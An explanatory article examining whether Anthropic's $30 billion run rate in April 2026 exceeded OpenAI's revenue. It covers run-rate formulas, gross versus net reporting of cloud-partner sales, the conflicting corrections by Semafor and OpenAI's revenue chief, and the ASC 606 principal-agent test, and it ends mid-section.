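# Whether Anthropic's $30 billion run rate in April 2026 surpassed OpenAI's revenue

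## The two revenue figures and how they were calculated

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are San Francisco companies that develop large language models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants. OpenAI was the bigger business for years, and at the end of 2025 its revenue was still running at more than twice Anthropic's. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic seemed to overtake it. On 31 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was earning $2 billion a month, which comes to $24 billion a year. Six days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year.

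Many reports concluded that Anthropic had become the larger company by revenue. The news site Semafor and OpenAI's revenue chief disputed this, because the two companies account differently for sales made through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Both companies were private in April and published no regular accounts, so the comparison relied on about one sentence from each.

### What the companies sell

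Both companies sell subscriptions to individuals and employers, who pay a fixed monthly fee for ChatGPT or Claude. In March 2026, OpenAI counted more than 50 million subscribers and more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, so most of its users paid nothing.

Both companies also sell direct access to their models. Software developers connect their programs to a model through an application programming interface (API) and pay for each token the model reads or writes. A token may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark, and a thousand tokens make roughly 750 words of English. At $10 per million tokens, for example, a firm whose programs use 500 million tokens in a day owes $5,000 for that day. If it switches the programs off the next day, it owes nothing more. API revenue can therefore rise or fall much faster than subscription revenue.

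About 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business customers, according to *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile of the company by the investment firm InterCapital. Much of the demand is for Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. OpenAI said that just over 40% of its own revenue came from businesses, with the rest coming mainly from consumers.

Large firms often prefer to buy AI models from the cloud company that already hosts their data and bills them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude to their cloud customers, and in April Anthropic described it as the only frontier model available on all three platforms. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through Azure. In these sales, the customer pays the cloud company, and only part of the money reaches the company that built the model.

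### The two announcements

OpenAI gave its figure when it announced that it had closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion. "We are now generating $2B in revenue per month," it wrote, adding that it had been making $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024. Its revenue had therefore grown about sixfold in fifteen months. OpenAI gave no annual figure. Others multiplied the monthly figure by 12 to get $24 billion, including Martin Peers, a columnist at the technology news site The Information, who called it the "implicit" annual rate.

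Anthropic gave its figure in an announcement of a deal with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for computing capacity. It wrote that its "run-rate revenue has now surpassed $30 billion," up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It also said that more than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year at their current pace, twice as many as in February.

So OpenAI published a round monthly sum and Anthropic published a floor under an annual pace. Neither explained its arithmetic.

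Anthropic's earlier figures show how quickly the gap had closed. Anthropic (2026) put its run rate at $14 billion on 12 February, when it announced a funding round. On 3 March Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the figure had topped $19 billion, as relayed in PYMNTS's *Enterprises Drive Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue to $19 Billion*. A day later Heath (2026), in *Anthropic is going to be just fine*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had confirmed the total to investors at a Morgan Stanley conference and said that $6 billion of it was added in February alone.

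There is less evidence for OpenAI's figure. The Information reported in early March that OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion at the end of February. *OpenAI tops US$25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports*, published by The Standard, noted that Reuters could not verify this. The report is roughly consistent with OpenAI's own statement four weeks later that it was making $2 billion a month, since a twelfth of $25 billion is $2.08 billion. The apparent drop from $25 billion in February to $24 billion in March is therefore probably due to rounding rather than a fall in sales.

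| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | $21.4 billion | 42% |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | no figure | |
| End of February | over $19 billion | over $25 billion | 76% |
| 31 March | no figure | $24 billion ($2 billion a month) | |
| 6 April | over $30 billion | no figure | 125% of the 31 March figure |

### Run rate and recognized revenue

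Every number in that table is a run rate, also called annualized revenue. A run rate is the revenue from a recent short period, usually four weeks or a month, scaled up to a full year. Recognized revenue is the revenue a company books for a past period under accounting rules, which tie it to the delivery of the service. For example, a customer who pays $240 in January for a year's subscription adds $20 to recognized revenue in each of the twelve months. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) describes a registration statement in which Anthropic reported $16.29 billion in recognized revenue for the first half of 2026.

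The two measures are nearly equal when a company's sales barely change, but they differ widely when it is growing fast. The AI Track's *OpenAI Raised $122 Billion at an $852 Billion Valuation* cites a CNBC figure of $13.1 billion for OpenAI's revenue in 2025. OpenAI's run rate at the end of that year was $21.4 billion. These figures can both be right because the first adds up twelve months of revenue, most of which were much smaller than December, while the second projects revenue from the latest weeks over a full year.

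Within hours of Anthropic's announcement, reporters confused its run rate with its revenue for the year. The South African broadcaster eNCA reported in *Anthropic partners with Broadcom and Google for AI chips* that the company was on pace for some $30 billion in revenue "this year". Anthropic had made no forecast for the year. Its revenue in January and February had come in at less than two thirds of that pace, and its revenue for the remaining months was unknown.

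A run rate also multiplies any unusual revenue in the weeks it covers. In May, the programmer Willison (2026) cited an anonymous consultant's story that one client had spent half a billion dollars in a single month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. Multiplied by 12, as Willison pointed out, that month's spending would add $6 billion to the run rate, even though the client presumably set a limit the next month.

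No auditor checks a run rate before a private company publishes it. Willison argued that lying about revenue to people investing billions would be securities fraud, and that the true figures were bound to come out once Anthropic filed to go public. The technology analyst Evans (2026) made the same point. This is a good argument against fabrication, but a weaker one against a flattering choice of method, so the method needs examining.

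### The formula

What is known of it comes from reporters with unnamed sources. OpenAI multiplies its total revenue for a recent four-week period by 13, a person with direct knowledge of its finances told The Information. Anthropic's version has two parts, which Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews described in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted:

run rate = (usage revenue of the last 28 days × 13) + (subscription revenue of one month × 12)

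The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, a summary of The Information's reporting, has the same formula for both companies.

The two multipliers, 13 and 12, suit the two kinds of sale. Customers who pay by the token are charged for use every day, and business customers probably use more on working days. A 28-day window always contains four of each day of the week, while a calendar month can contain five of some. Thirteen 28-day windows make 364 days, or almost a year. Subscribers pay monthly, so their payments are multiplied by 12.

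Suppose, with invented amounts, that Anthropic's usage customers spent $1.85 billion over 28 days and its subscribers paid $500 million for the month. Multiplying the first amount by 13 and the second by 12 gives $24.05 billion and $6 billion, for a run rate of just over $30 billion. If all of the $30 billion came from usage, it would represent about $2.3 billion of sales in 28 days, and if all of it came from subscriptions, $2.5 billion in a month. Either way, customers were spending roughly $82 million a day. OpenAI's $2 billion a month is about $65 million a day in a 31-day month, or $67 million in a 30-day month.

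The difference between the formulas is too small to account for the gap. OpenAI's figure would have to be 25% higher to match Anthropic's, but the choice of formula changes the result by about 3% at most. At constant daily sales, multiplying 28 days of revenue by 13 covers 364 days, while multiplying a month's revenue by 12 covers 360 days for a 30-day month and 372 for a 31-day month. If the $2 billion was OpenAI's revenue for the 31 days of March, the four-week method would give $23.5 billion instead of $24 billion. If it was for a 30-day month, the result would be $24.3 billion.

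GMT8 Press' *OpenAI's annual revenue exceeds 25 billion dollars, Anthropic closing the gap* (2026), another second-hand summary of The Information's reporting, says OpenAI multiplies four weeks of revenue by 12, which would make the discrepancy larger. That method would omit 29 days of the year and understate the total by about 8%. The 12 looks like a mistake, since The Information's own column gives the multiplier as 13. Even if OpenAI did use 12, correcting for it would raise its $25 billion only to about $27 billion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) returned to the subject in September and also reported that the companies annualize in roughly similar ways, so it looked for other explanations of the difference.

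### Why the dates matter

The choice of weeks affects a run-rate figure more than the choice of multiplier. Anthropic's run rate rose from $19 billion in early March to $30 billion on 6 April, an increase of 58% in about five weeks. That is about 10% a week, so two accurate figures measured a week apart would differ by around $3 billion.

The two announcements were six days apart, which explains part of the $6 billion gap in the headlines. If Anthropic's growth was smooth, its run rate was a little under $28 billion on 31 March, the day OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month. OpenAI was growing more slowly, from $21.4 billion to $25 billion in two months, or about 8% a month. At that rate, its run rate at the end of March would have been about $27 billion, or $2.25 billion a month, which still rounds to $2 billion. But a company announcing a record funding round had every reason to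 report $2.2 billion if it could, so OpenAI's run rate was probably nearer to $24 billion or $25 billion. On the companies' own ways of counting, then, Anthropic was already ahead at the end of March, by between $1 billion and $4 billion.

The length of the period used to calculate a run rate can matter as much as its date. According to GMT8 Press, OpenAI's annualized revenue in early March would have been around $30 billion if the company had counted only its best recent week. That is a fifth higher than its run rate over a longer period at nearly the same time. This $30 billion is not comparable to Anthropic's, because Anthropic's figure averages four weeks of growth, and its latest week must have been higher than that average.

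### Gross and net reporting

A larger difference is what each company counts as revenue. Suppose a customer spends $1 on an AI model through a cloud partner, which keeps 30 cents and passes on 70. Under gross reporting, the AI company books the full $1 as revenue and the partner's 30 cents as a cost. Under net reporting, it books only the 70 cents as revenue. Its profit and cash are the same either way, but its revenue is 43% higher under gross reporting.

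Anthropic reports its cloud sales gross. It counts everything customers pay for Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as revenue, and lists the partners' shares under sales and marketing costs, according to The Decoder. OpenAI reports its Azure sales net, counting only the 20% of customer payments for its models that Microsoft passes on. A dollar of Claude sales through a cloud partner therefore adds five times as much to Anthropic's run rate as a dollar of Azure sales adds to OpenAI's.

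US accounting rules allow both treatments, depending on whether the AI company or the cloud partner counts as the seller. The difference doesn't affect subscriptions or tokens that customers buy directly from the two companies. How much it distorts the April comparison depends on how much Anthropic sold through cloud partners and how much the partners kept. Anthropic's announcement included neither number. Critics estimate the overstatement at about $8 billion, which would put OpenAI ahead.

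## The view that Anthropic had passed OpenAI

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Sri Muppidi, who writes the Dealmaker column at The Information, compared the $30 billion with the $25 billion OpenAI had reached at the end of February. Muppidi judged that Anthropic had probably passed OpenAI, even after allowing for the companies' different treatment of cloud sales.

Anthropic led by $5 billion or $6 billion, depending on which OpenAI figure one uses, so an accounting correction would have to remove at least a sixth to a fifth of its run rate to erase the lead. The critics' $8 billion correction would do so, leaving $22 billion. But Anthropic was growing by about 10% a week, and two more weeks at that pace would have brought even the reduced figure to more than $26 billion, above either OpenAI figure. On this reasoning, the accounting could delay the overtaking by a few weeks but not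 prevent it.

Martin Peers compared the two run rates that evening and reached the same conclusion, writing in The Information that Anthropic's number "implies Anthropic has now passed OpenAI". Investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and OpenAI at $852 billion in March, or less than $13 for each dollar of Anthropic's new run rate and about $35 for each dollar of OpenAI's annualized revenue. Peers therefore thought OpenAI was overvalued. He also complained that both companies published run rates instead of proper accounts, and wanted them to go public soon.

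Many other writers made only the simple comparison. SaaStr, a site for software entrepreneurs, declared that Anthropic had just passed OpenAI, months before the August date that it attributed to the research group Epoch AI. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, wrote in *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) that Anthropic had "just passed" OpenAI with far fewer users, and did not mention the accounting. He had looked for a company in any industry that had grown as fast from a similar size without acquisitions, and found none. Articles like these show how widely people held the view, but they add no evidence for it, because they all rely on the same two announcements.

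### Evidence of Anthropic's growth

The number of million-dollar customers at Anthropic has doubled to more than 1,000 since February, which supports this view. The run rate rose from $14 billion to $30 billion over the same period, as one would expect if big companies were behind the growth. But if Anthropic annualizes a customer's spending as it does its own revenue, a firm qualifies by spending only about $77,000 in four weeks. A thousand customers at the $1 million threshold would also account for just $1 billion of the $30 billion.

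Anthropic grew faster than it had expected. Muppidi reported that in mid-December the company had projected a run rate of $32 billion for the end of 2026, with a more conservative goal of $28 billion. It beat the conservative goal in a little over three months.

In May, Dario Amodei told a developer conference that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter on an annualized basis, Fortune (2026) reported. An annualized rate assumes that one quarter's growth repeats four times, so 80-fold growth means the business had roughly tripled in three months (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81). VentureBeat cautioned that a rate like this can make one strong quarter look like a lasting trend. It is still a useful check on the April figure, because tripling $9 billion gives $27 billion at the end of March, close to the $28 billion that smooth growth would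 imply. In a podcast interview, also in May, transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, chief financial officer Krishna Rao said that Anthropic had ended the quarter above $30 billion. Either number exceeds OpenAI's $24 billion or $25 billion.

Rao credited the growth to new models, each of which let customers do work they could not do with the previous one. According to a summary of the same interview, Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), Anthropic's annualized net dollar retention was above 500%. This measure compares existing customers' current spending with what they spent a year earlier, so those customers were on course to spend more than five times as much within a year.

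Coding was the largest known source of demand. Claude Code alone had a run rate of $2.5 billion in February, when the whole company's was $14 billion. The share of companies on the payments platform Ramp that paid for Anthropic's products also rose from one in 25 to one in five over a year, according to GAI Insights' *Wow. Anthropic Now Expected To Have MORE Revenue Than OpenAI This Year*. Ramp's customers may not be typical of all businesses, but the figure comes from their payments rather than from Anthropic.

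Anthropic's shortage of computing capacity would also be hard to explain if the company had merely exaggerated its sales. Amodei blamed the unexpected growth for Anthropic's difficulties in serving customers, and the company turned to a data center belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceX for help.

### OpenAI's missed targets

The comparison also holds only if OpenAI's revenue did not jump unnoticed in March. The best evidence on this is a Wall Street Journal article by Berber Jin, published three weeks after Anthropic's announcement and reposted by Low (2026) under the title *OpenAI Is Missing Key Revenue, User Targets Affecting Plans For IPO*. Citing people familiar with OpenAI's finances, Jin reported that the company had missed several monthly revenue targets earlier in the year after losing ground to Anthropic in coding and sales to businesses.

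ChatGPT grew more slowly toward the end of 2025 and missed both its revenue target for the year and an internal goal of one billion weekly users. Jin's sources said that Google's Gemini had taken some of ChatGPT's market share and that OpenAI was struggling to keep subscribers. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had told colleagues she was worried that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough.

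OpenAI said its business was "firing on all cylinders" and denied any rift between Friar and the chief executive, Sam Altman. A spokesperson called the report "clickbait" and said the enterprise business had never been in a better position. The Next Web pointed out that none of this contradicted the specific claims about missed targets.

Still, a company can miss an ambitious target while growing quickly. At its early-2026 pace of about 8% a month, OpenAI's run rate would more than double in a year. Jin's report makes a hidden surge in March unlikely, but it does not suggest that OpenAI's sales fell, and Anthropic closed the gap mainly through its own growth.

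OpenAI may also have chosen to earn less from each user. Albergotti (2026), in *Is revenue the wrong way to value AI?*, described running out of tokens quickly on a $20 Claude subscription and having to pay extra, while OpenAI's rival coding tool, Codex, allowed much more use. Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, had written a week earlier that Anthropic was winning on revenue among businesses, and now doubted that revenue was much of a guide to who would win in the long run. That is a reason to care less about which company had more revenue in April, but it doesn't affect whether Anthropic's was higher.

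### Was the growth plausible?

Some readers did not believe the $30 billion figure. In *AI Is Really Weird*, the technology writer Zitron calculated that Anthropic's monthly revenue had risen from about $750 million in December to $2.5 billion by early April. Zitron found the rise to $1.16 billion by February ridiculous but not entirely impossible. The further jump by April seemed suspicious to Zitron, especially because there were few public examples of businesses doing anything substantial with Claude.

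Zitron suggested that much of the new revenue came from existing customers using more tokens for the same work. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, and both could take in up to a million tokens at once, five times as many as before. A programmer who loads a large codebase into the model may pay to have it read again with every question. On OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, weekly use of Opus rose from about 370 billion tokens on the previous version to more than a trillion by the end of March. These totals don't show whether customers used more tokens per task or ran more tasks. Both produce revenue, so even if Zitron was right about the cause, customers were still paying Anthropic $2.5 billion a month, though they might later decide to pay less.

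Some of Anthropic's revenue may have come from wasteful use. Meta employees were competing on an internal leaderboard to use the most tokens, and used 60 trillion in a month across several companies' models. Zitron estimated that Meta might be paying Anthropic $300 million a month or more. Subtracting $300 million a month would lower Anthropic's run rate by $3.6 billion, to about $26 billion, which is still above OpenAI's figure.

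Zitron also accused Anthropic of "cherry-picking" four-week periods that included the launch of a new model. The dates don't support this for April, because the four weeks before 6 April began on 9 March, nearly three weeks after Sonnet 4.6 came out. Revenue didn't drop back afterwards either. Willison noted that by late May Anthropic was reporting a run rate of more than $47 billion.

A court filing is harder to explain. On 9 March, Rao declared under oath that Anthropic's revenue to date exceeded $5 billion. The Information had reported revenue of $4.5 billion for 2025, and the published run rates imply roughly another $3 billion between New Year and the declaration. The total would be about $7.5 billion, which does exceed $5 billion, but that is a strange way to describe it, and nobody has explained the wording. Zitron argued in a second article in May, *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*,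 that Rao had every reason to give the larger number, because Anthropic was trying to convince the court of how much business it stood to lose.

In the same article, Zitron converted the run rates into monthly revenue of $1.17 billion for January, $1.58 billion for February and $2.5 billion for March. The total of $5.25 billion was higher than the $4.8 billion that The Wall Street Journal had just reported for the first quarter. But this method counts some revenue too early. The run rate announced on 12 February covered the four weeks before that date, so it overstates January, when sales were lower. Assigning each run rate to the middle of its four weeks and assuming steady growth in between gives about $4.8 billion for the quarter, which matches the Journal's figure.

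Anthropic published the $30 billion figure when it announced a computing deal, but published the previous and next figures when it raised money, so Willison's point about securities fraud applies less directly to the $30 billion. The match with the quarterly revenue is better evidence. It leaves little reason to doubt the run rate as Anthropic calculated it, but does not settle whether customers' payments to cloud partners belong in the total.

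### A month, a quarter or a year

People who said that Anthropic had "surpassed" OpenAI could have meant that it was earning more at that moment, that it had earned more over a quarter, or that it would earn more over a year. The April announcements supported only the first claim, showing that Anthropic's revenue was higher than OpenAI's over about four weeks in March and early April, by each company's own accounting.

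OpenAI still had more revenue than Anthropic over the first quarter as a whole. Its run rate was between $21 billion and $25 billion throughout, or roughly $2 billion a month, while Anthropic started the year at $750 million a month. The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter* later gave the total for OpenAI, and Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gave $4.73 billion for Anthropic. The second quarter, which had barely begun when Anthropic made its announcement, was the first in which its sales were higher than OpenAI's, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026).

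OpenAI's lead was even larger over the whole of 2025, when it made $13.1 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's reported $4.5 billion. Claims about 2026, such as the GAI Insights headline that Anthropic was expected to have more revenue "this year", were forecasts. This forecast was reasonable, because at the April rates Anthropic was taking in about $500 million a month more than OpenAI, enough to make up its first-quarter shortfall by the end of June even if neither company grew further. But it assumed that customers who pay by the token would keep spending as they had in March, and that Anthropic's way of counting cloud sales was a fair basis for comparison.

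## The view that OpenAI was still ahead

Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, two people challenged how it counted revenue. On 10 April, Albergotti (2026) reported in the Semafor article *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* that OpenAI would probably still be ahead if it counted cloud sales as Anthropic does, which would add about $8 billion to its total. On 12 April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic had inflated its run rate by about $8 billion.

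### The Semafor report

Muppidi (2026), in *Anthropic's Revenue Math Comes Into Focus*, had already explained the accounting difference on 24 March, but could not calculate how much it reduced OpenAI's revenue. Albergotti cited a person familiar with the figures, who said that OpenAI would add up to $8 billion to its run rate if it counted the full price that customers pay through cloud partners, instead of only its 20% share.

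Albergotti gave no total for OpenAI. Adding $8 billion to its $24 billion or $25 billion gives $32 billion or $33 billion, a little more than Anthropic's $30 billion.

The size of OpenAI's Azure business follows from the same numbers. OpenAI already counts 20 cents of each dollar, so switching to gross reporting adds the other 80:

added revenue = 0.8 × customers' spending on OpenAI's models through the cloud partner

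If the added revenue was $8 billion, customers must have been spending $10 billion a year, and OpenAI must already have been counting $2 billion of that, or about 8% of its run rate.

OpenAI could have been ahead with a smaller Azure business than that. It needed only another $5 billion or $6 billion to match Anthropic, which corresponds to $6.3 billion to $7.5 billion of Azure sales. OpenAI's cut of those sales would be 5% or 6% of its revenue. In *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra, Asplund estimated that the share was actually 10% and that OpenAI's gross run rate was about $35 billion. Asplund used the same logic as Albergotti but a larger figure for the Azure business.

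The best case for the view that OpenAI was still ahead is that a dollar of cloud sales added more to Anthropic's run rate than to OpenAI's. Nobody disputed this, and the research group Epoch AI later noted that it inflates Anthropic's reported revenue relative to OpenAI's. Only the size of the effect was in question, and a fairly modest effect was enough to put OpenAI ahead.

Albergotti was cautious, however, claiming to have only part of the answer and warning that leaked revenue numbers hardly ever match the ones companies publish when they go public. "Up to" $8 billion is a ceiling, and OpenAI would still have been behind if the true figure was $4 billion. The percentages the two companies receive also vary by partnership, which makes their revenues hard to compare on the same basis. The article ended by saying that "blurry projections" suggested Anthropic hadn't quite overtaken OpenAI,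 though the headline stated this as a fact.

### The Dresser memo

The Verge and CNBC obtained Dresser's memo and reported on it on 13 April. She had been at OpenAI for about four months. She left in August, when The Information (2026) reported that the company had replaced her.

Most of the memo was about selling to businesses. Dresser wrote that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", and that demand through its new partnership with Amazon was "frankly staggering", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). She wrote that Anthropic's focus on coding had given it an "early wedge", but argued that "you do not want to be a single-product company in a platform war". She also said Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not acquiring enough computing capacity, and had built its public message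 on "fear, restriction, and the idea that a small group of elites should control AI".

Dresser also wrote that Anthropic used an "accounting treatment that makes revenue look bigger than it is", meaning that it counted the shares of its sales that Amazon and Google keep. She estimated that this overstated its run rate by roughly $8 billion. Gizmodo and others subtracted that amount from Anthropic's $30 billion and got $22 billion, less than OpenAI's $24 billion.

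In Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*, Dresser defended net reporting by saying that OpenAI's figures were closer to the standards it "would be held to as a public company". This is not a strong argument, because US rules also let public companies report gross revenue if they count as the seller.

OpenAI's revenue also includes money that it passes on to a cloud company. It pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue under an arrangement separate from the Azure sales, and Muppidi reported that OpenAI's financial statements count sales before that payment. Deducting 20% from $24 billion leaves about $19 billion, less than the $22 billion that Dresser's correction leaves Anthropic. OpenAI can reply that it sells ChatGPT to customers itself, so the payment to Microsoft is a cost of doing business rather than a reseller's cut, but Anthropic says much the same about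 its payments to Amazon and Google.

OpenAI did not always use net figures either. In September, news outlets reported that its annualized revenue was $70 billion. In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Mills (2026) found that the figure was $50 billion by OpenAI's usual method. The other $20 billion came from an attempt to "gross up" its revenue for investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. Albergotti had reported this kind of calculation in April, and it was the opposite of the one in Dresser's memo.

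### Two different corrections

Albergotti and Dresser both correct for the companies' different accounting methods. Albergotti restates only OpenAI's figure, to compare gross revenue, while Dresser restates only Anthropic's, to compare net revenue.

| Basis | OpenAI | Anthropic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each company reported | $24 billion | $30 billion | Anthropic ahead by $6 billion |
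| Both gross, with Albergotti's figure | up to $32 billion | $30 billion | OpenAI ahead by up to $2 billion |
| Both net, with Dresser's figure | $24 billion | about $22 billion | OpenAI ahead by about $2 billion |

Applying both corrections at once would be a mistake, because it would count OpenAI's sales gross and Anthropic's net. OpenAI would then appear to lead by $10 billion, with $32 billion to Anthropic's $22 billion. The original comparison made the opposite error, counting OpenAI's sales net and Anthropic's gross.

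One correction can also be right while the other is wrong. Albergotti's depends on how much customers spend on OpenAI's models through Azure and on the 80 cents of each dollar that Microsoft keeps, while Dresser's depends on how much they spend on Claude through Anthropic's cloud partners and on the share those partners keep. If Anthropic's partners keep a much smaller share than Microsoft does, OpenAI could be ahead on gross revenue but behind on net revenue.

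In that case the answer would depend on what one wants to measure. Gross figures show how much customers spend on each company's models, while net figures are closer to what each company receives, which matters more for paying its bills. Albergotti's $32 billion is an odd measure of OpenAI's revenue because OpenAI treats Microsoft as the seller on Azure, and so neither receives nor books the extra $8 billion.

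Later accounts often confused the two claims. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Investor Doubts Emerge as OpenAI’s Sky-High Valuation Faces a Reality Check*, for example, reports that Dresser alleged Anthropic's run rate was inflated by "as much as" $8 billion. But the $8 billion was an upper limit only in Albergotti's claim about what OpenAI might add. Dresser had given it as a rough estimate of what Anthropic should subtract. "As much as" allows for a much smaller correction, and Anthropic would stay ahead if the correction was less than about $5 billion. Morningstar gave Anthropic's annual revenue as $8 billion, either using a figure from the previous year or mistaking the disputed amount for revenue.

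### Whether one calculation lies behind both

The two $8 billion figures, published or sent two days apart, may come from the same calculation. The amount that Microsoft keeps from OpenAI's Azure sales has no obvious connection to the amount that Amazon and Google keep from Claude sales, so it would be a surprising coincidence if separate calculations produced the same number.

If so, it was more likely about OpenAI's revenue than Anthropic's. OpenAI receives a fifth of what customers pay for its models on Azure, so it can work out the total by multiplying its own receipts by five. It can't work out Anthropic's cloud sales this way, because they go through Anthropic's contracts with other companies. Someone at OpenAI might have calculated how much its revenue would rise under Anthropic's method, and Dresser might then have described that increase as an overstatement by Anthropic. The two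 descriptions would have seemed interchangeable for telling staff who was ahead.

The confusion could also have gone the other way. Albergotti first called the $8 billion a "discrepancy" between the companies, which would fit either claim. But in the next sentence he explained that the figure was based on what OpenAI would add by counting revenue gross, and he more likely heard that detail from the source than invented it.

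Dresser's number might instead be a separate estimate based on OpenAI's terms with Microsoft. If Anthropic sold $10 billion a year through cloud partners and they kept 80% of it, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models, the overstatement would be exactly $8 billion. Cloud partners would then account for a third of Anthropic's sales, which is not absurd, but there is no good reason to assume that they keep 80%. Albergotti had warned that the percentages vary.

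The published accounts do not settle which of these explanations is right, so the memo should not count as independent confirmation of the Semafor report. Many readers probably took it as confirmation when the same number appeared twice in three days.

### How reliable the two sources were

Albergotti relied on several people for the 20-cent cut, which Muppidi had also reported, but on one unnamed person for the $8 billion. Albergotti doesn't say whether that person worked for OpenAI, Microsoft or an investor. The figure made OpenAI look good in a week when the company needed that. Still, OpenAI could know the amount precisely, and Sacra's estimate suggests that the figure was the right order of magnitude.

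Dresser made her claim under her own name, but she was an executive at a competitor and presumably could not see Anthropic's accounts. Her job was to win business customers from Anthropic, and the memo was meant to motivate the people who would help her do it.

OpenAI was also under pressure from investors. It had sent some of them a note that week arguing that its computing capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). On 14 April, the day after the memo became public, the Financial Times reported that some of OpenAI's backers were questioning its $852 billion valuation, in an article The Irish Times republished as *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s $852 billion valuation is under scrutiny from its own investors* reported that both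 companies were preparing to go public, OpenAI possibly as early as the fourth quarter. OpenAI therefore had much to gain from the claim that its main rival was a quarter smaller than it seemed.

Dresser's number could still be right, but it is also hard to reconcile with how resellers usually work. An $8 billion overstatement would mean that partners keep 27 cents of every dollar in Anthropic's run rate, which includes subscriptions and direct sales from which they may get nothing. If half of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud partners, they would have to keep 53 cents of each dollar they sold. In September, a source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would lower its revenue by only 6% to 10%. That would take $2 billion to $3 billion off the April figure and leave Anthropic ahead. The source may also have had an interest, but was at least in a position to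 know.

So Albergotti's claim is more credible than the memo's. The memo got more attention than Albergotti's few cautious paragraphs about accounting. It had a named author, a direct accusation and several quotable insults.

### Replies at the time

Anthropic had no immediate comment when Axios wrote about the memo. According to Drecksler's (2026) summary of CNBC's report, Anthropic's position was that its accounting followed generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the US standard, and that it was the principal in sales through cloud partners, which acted as distribution channels. That would justify gross reporting, but a figure that follows the rules can still mislead people who compare it with a competitor's. Anthropic's position also doesn't establish how much smaller its revenue would be under OpenAI's method.

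Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, told Morningstar that the two companies were in an "accounting arms race" before their share offerings and that neither was reporting on a basis that would pass an audit by one of the big accounting firms. That is a fair criticism of run rates, which are not an audited measure, but it goes too far if it means that gross or net reporting breaks the rules. Rolfes also thought the memo showed how worried OpenAI was about losing business customers, and called it an admission of the problem "dressed up as competitive intelligence".

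Muppidi's judgment on 6 April that Anthropic was probably ahead deserves some weight because the same reporter had explained the accounting two weeks earlier. But Muppidi had no figure for the adjustment in March, and Albergotti's figure would have been large enough to reverse the conclusion.

Albergotti wrote later in April that Anthropic was winning among businesses. This was consistent with the Semafor report, because OpenAI's consumer revenue could still have kept it ahead overall.

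Anthropic's rapid growth was a bigger problem for both claims. At 10% a week, its run rate would have reached about $32 billion on 12 April, the day Dresser sent her memo. That would have removed most or all of the lead that Albergotti's correction gave OpenAI. Subtracting Dresser's $8 billion would have left $24 billion, level with OpenAI. Anthropic seems to have kept up the pace, judging by the $47 billion that Willison noted in May. Even if OpenAI was still the larger company on 6 April, it probably wasn't by the end of the month.

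## Who counts as the seller when a model is bought through a cloud

Albergotti and Dresser both treated the accounting difference as something to correct, but whether either company was counting wrongly depends on who sells the model when a customer buys it through a cloud partner. The Decoder reported that Anthropic considers itself the primary provider in its cloud sales, while OpenAI considers Microsoft the primary provider on Azure. Both companies can be right because they have different arrangements with their partners.

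### The control test

US companies book revenue under ASC 606, a standard the Financial Accounting Standards Board issued in 2014. Under this standard, when two firms help supply one customer, a firm that controls the good or service before the customer gets it is the principal and books the full price. A firm that only arranges for the other firm to supply the customer is the agent and books only its fee.

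A firm controls something if it can direct how the thing is used and take nearly all the benefit from it. A shop controls the oranges on its shelves, for example. Control is harder to judge for services, because nobody can hold a service before someone performs it. Under ASC 606, a firm can control a service that another firm performs if it has the right to direct the other firm's work on its own behalf. A company that contracts to clean an office and sends a subcontractor can therefore be the principal, even if its own staff do none of the cleaning.

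The standard lists three indicators to help with unclear cases:

- The firm is mainly responsible for delivering what the customer ordered and for making sure it is acceptable.
- The firm bears inventory risk, meaning that it has bought the good or service, or committed to buy it, before finding a customer.
- The firm is free to set the price the customer pays.

These three indicators are only evidence about control. A firm can be the principal without meeting all of them, and an agent can sometimes influence prices.

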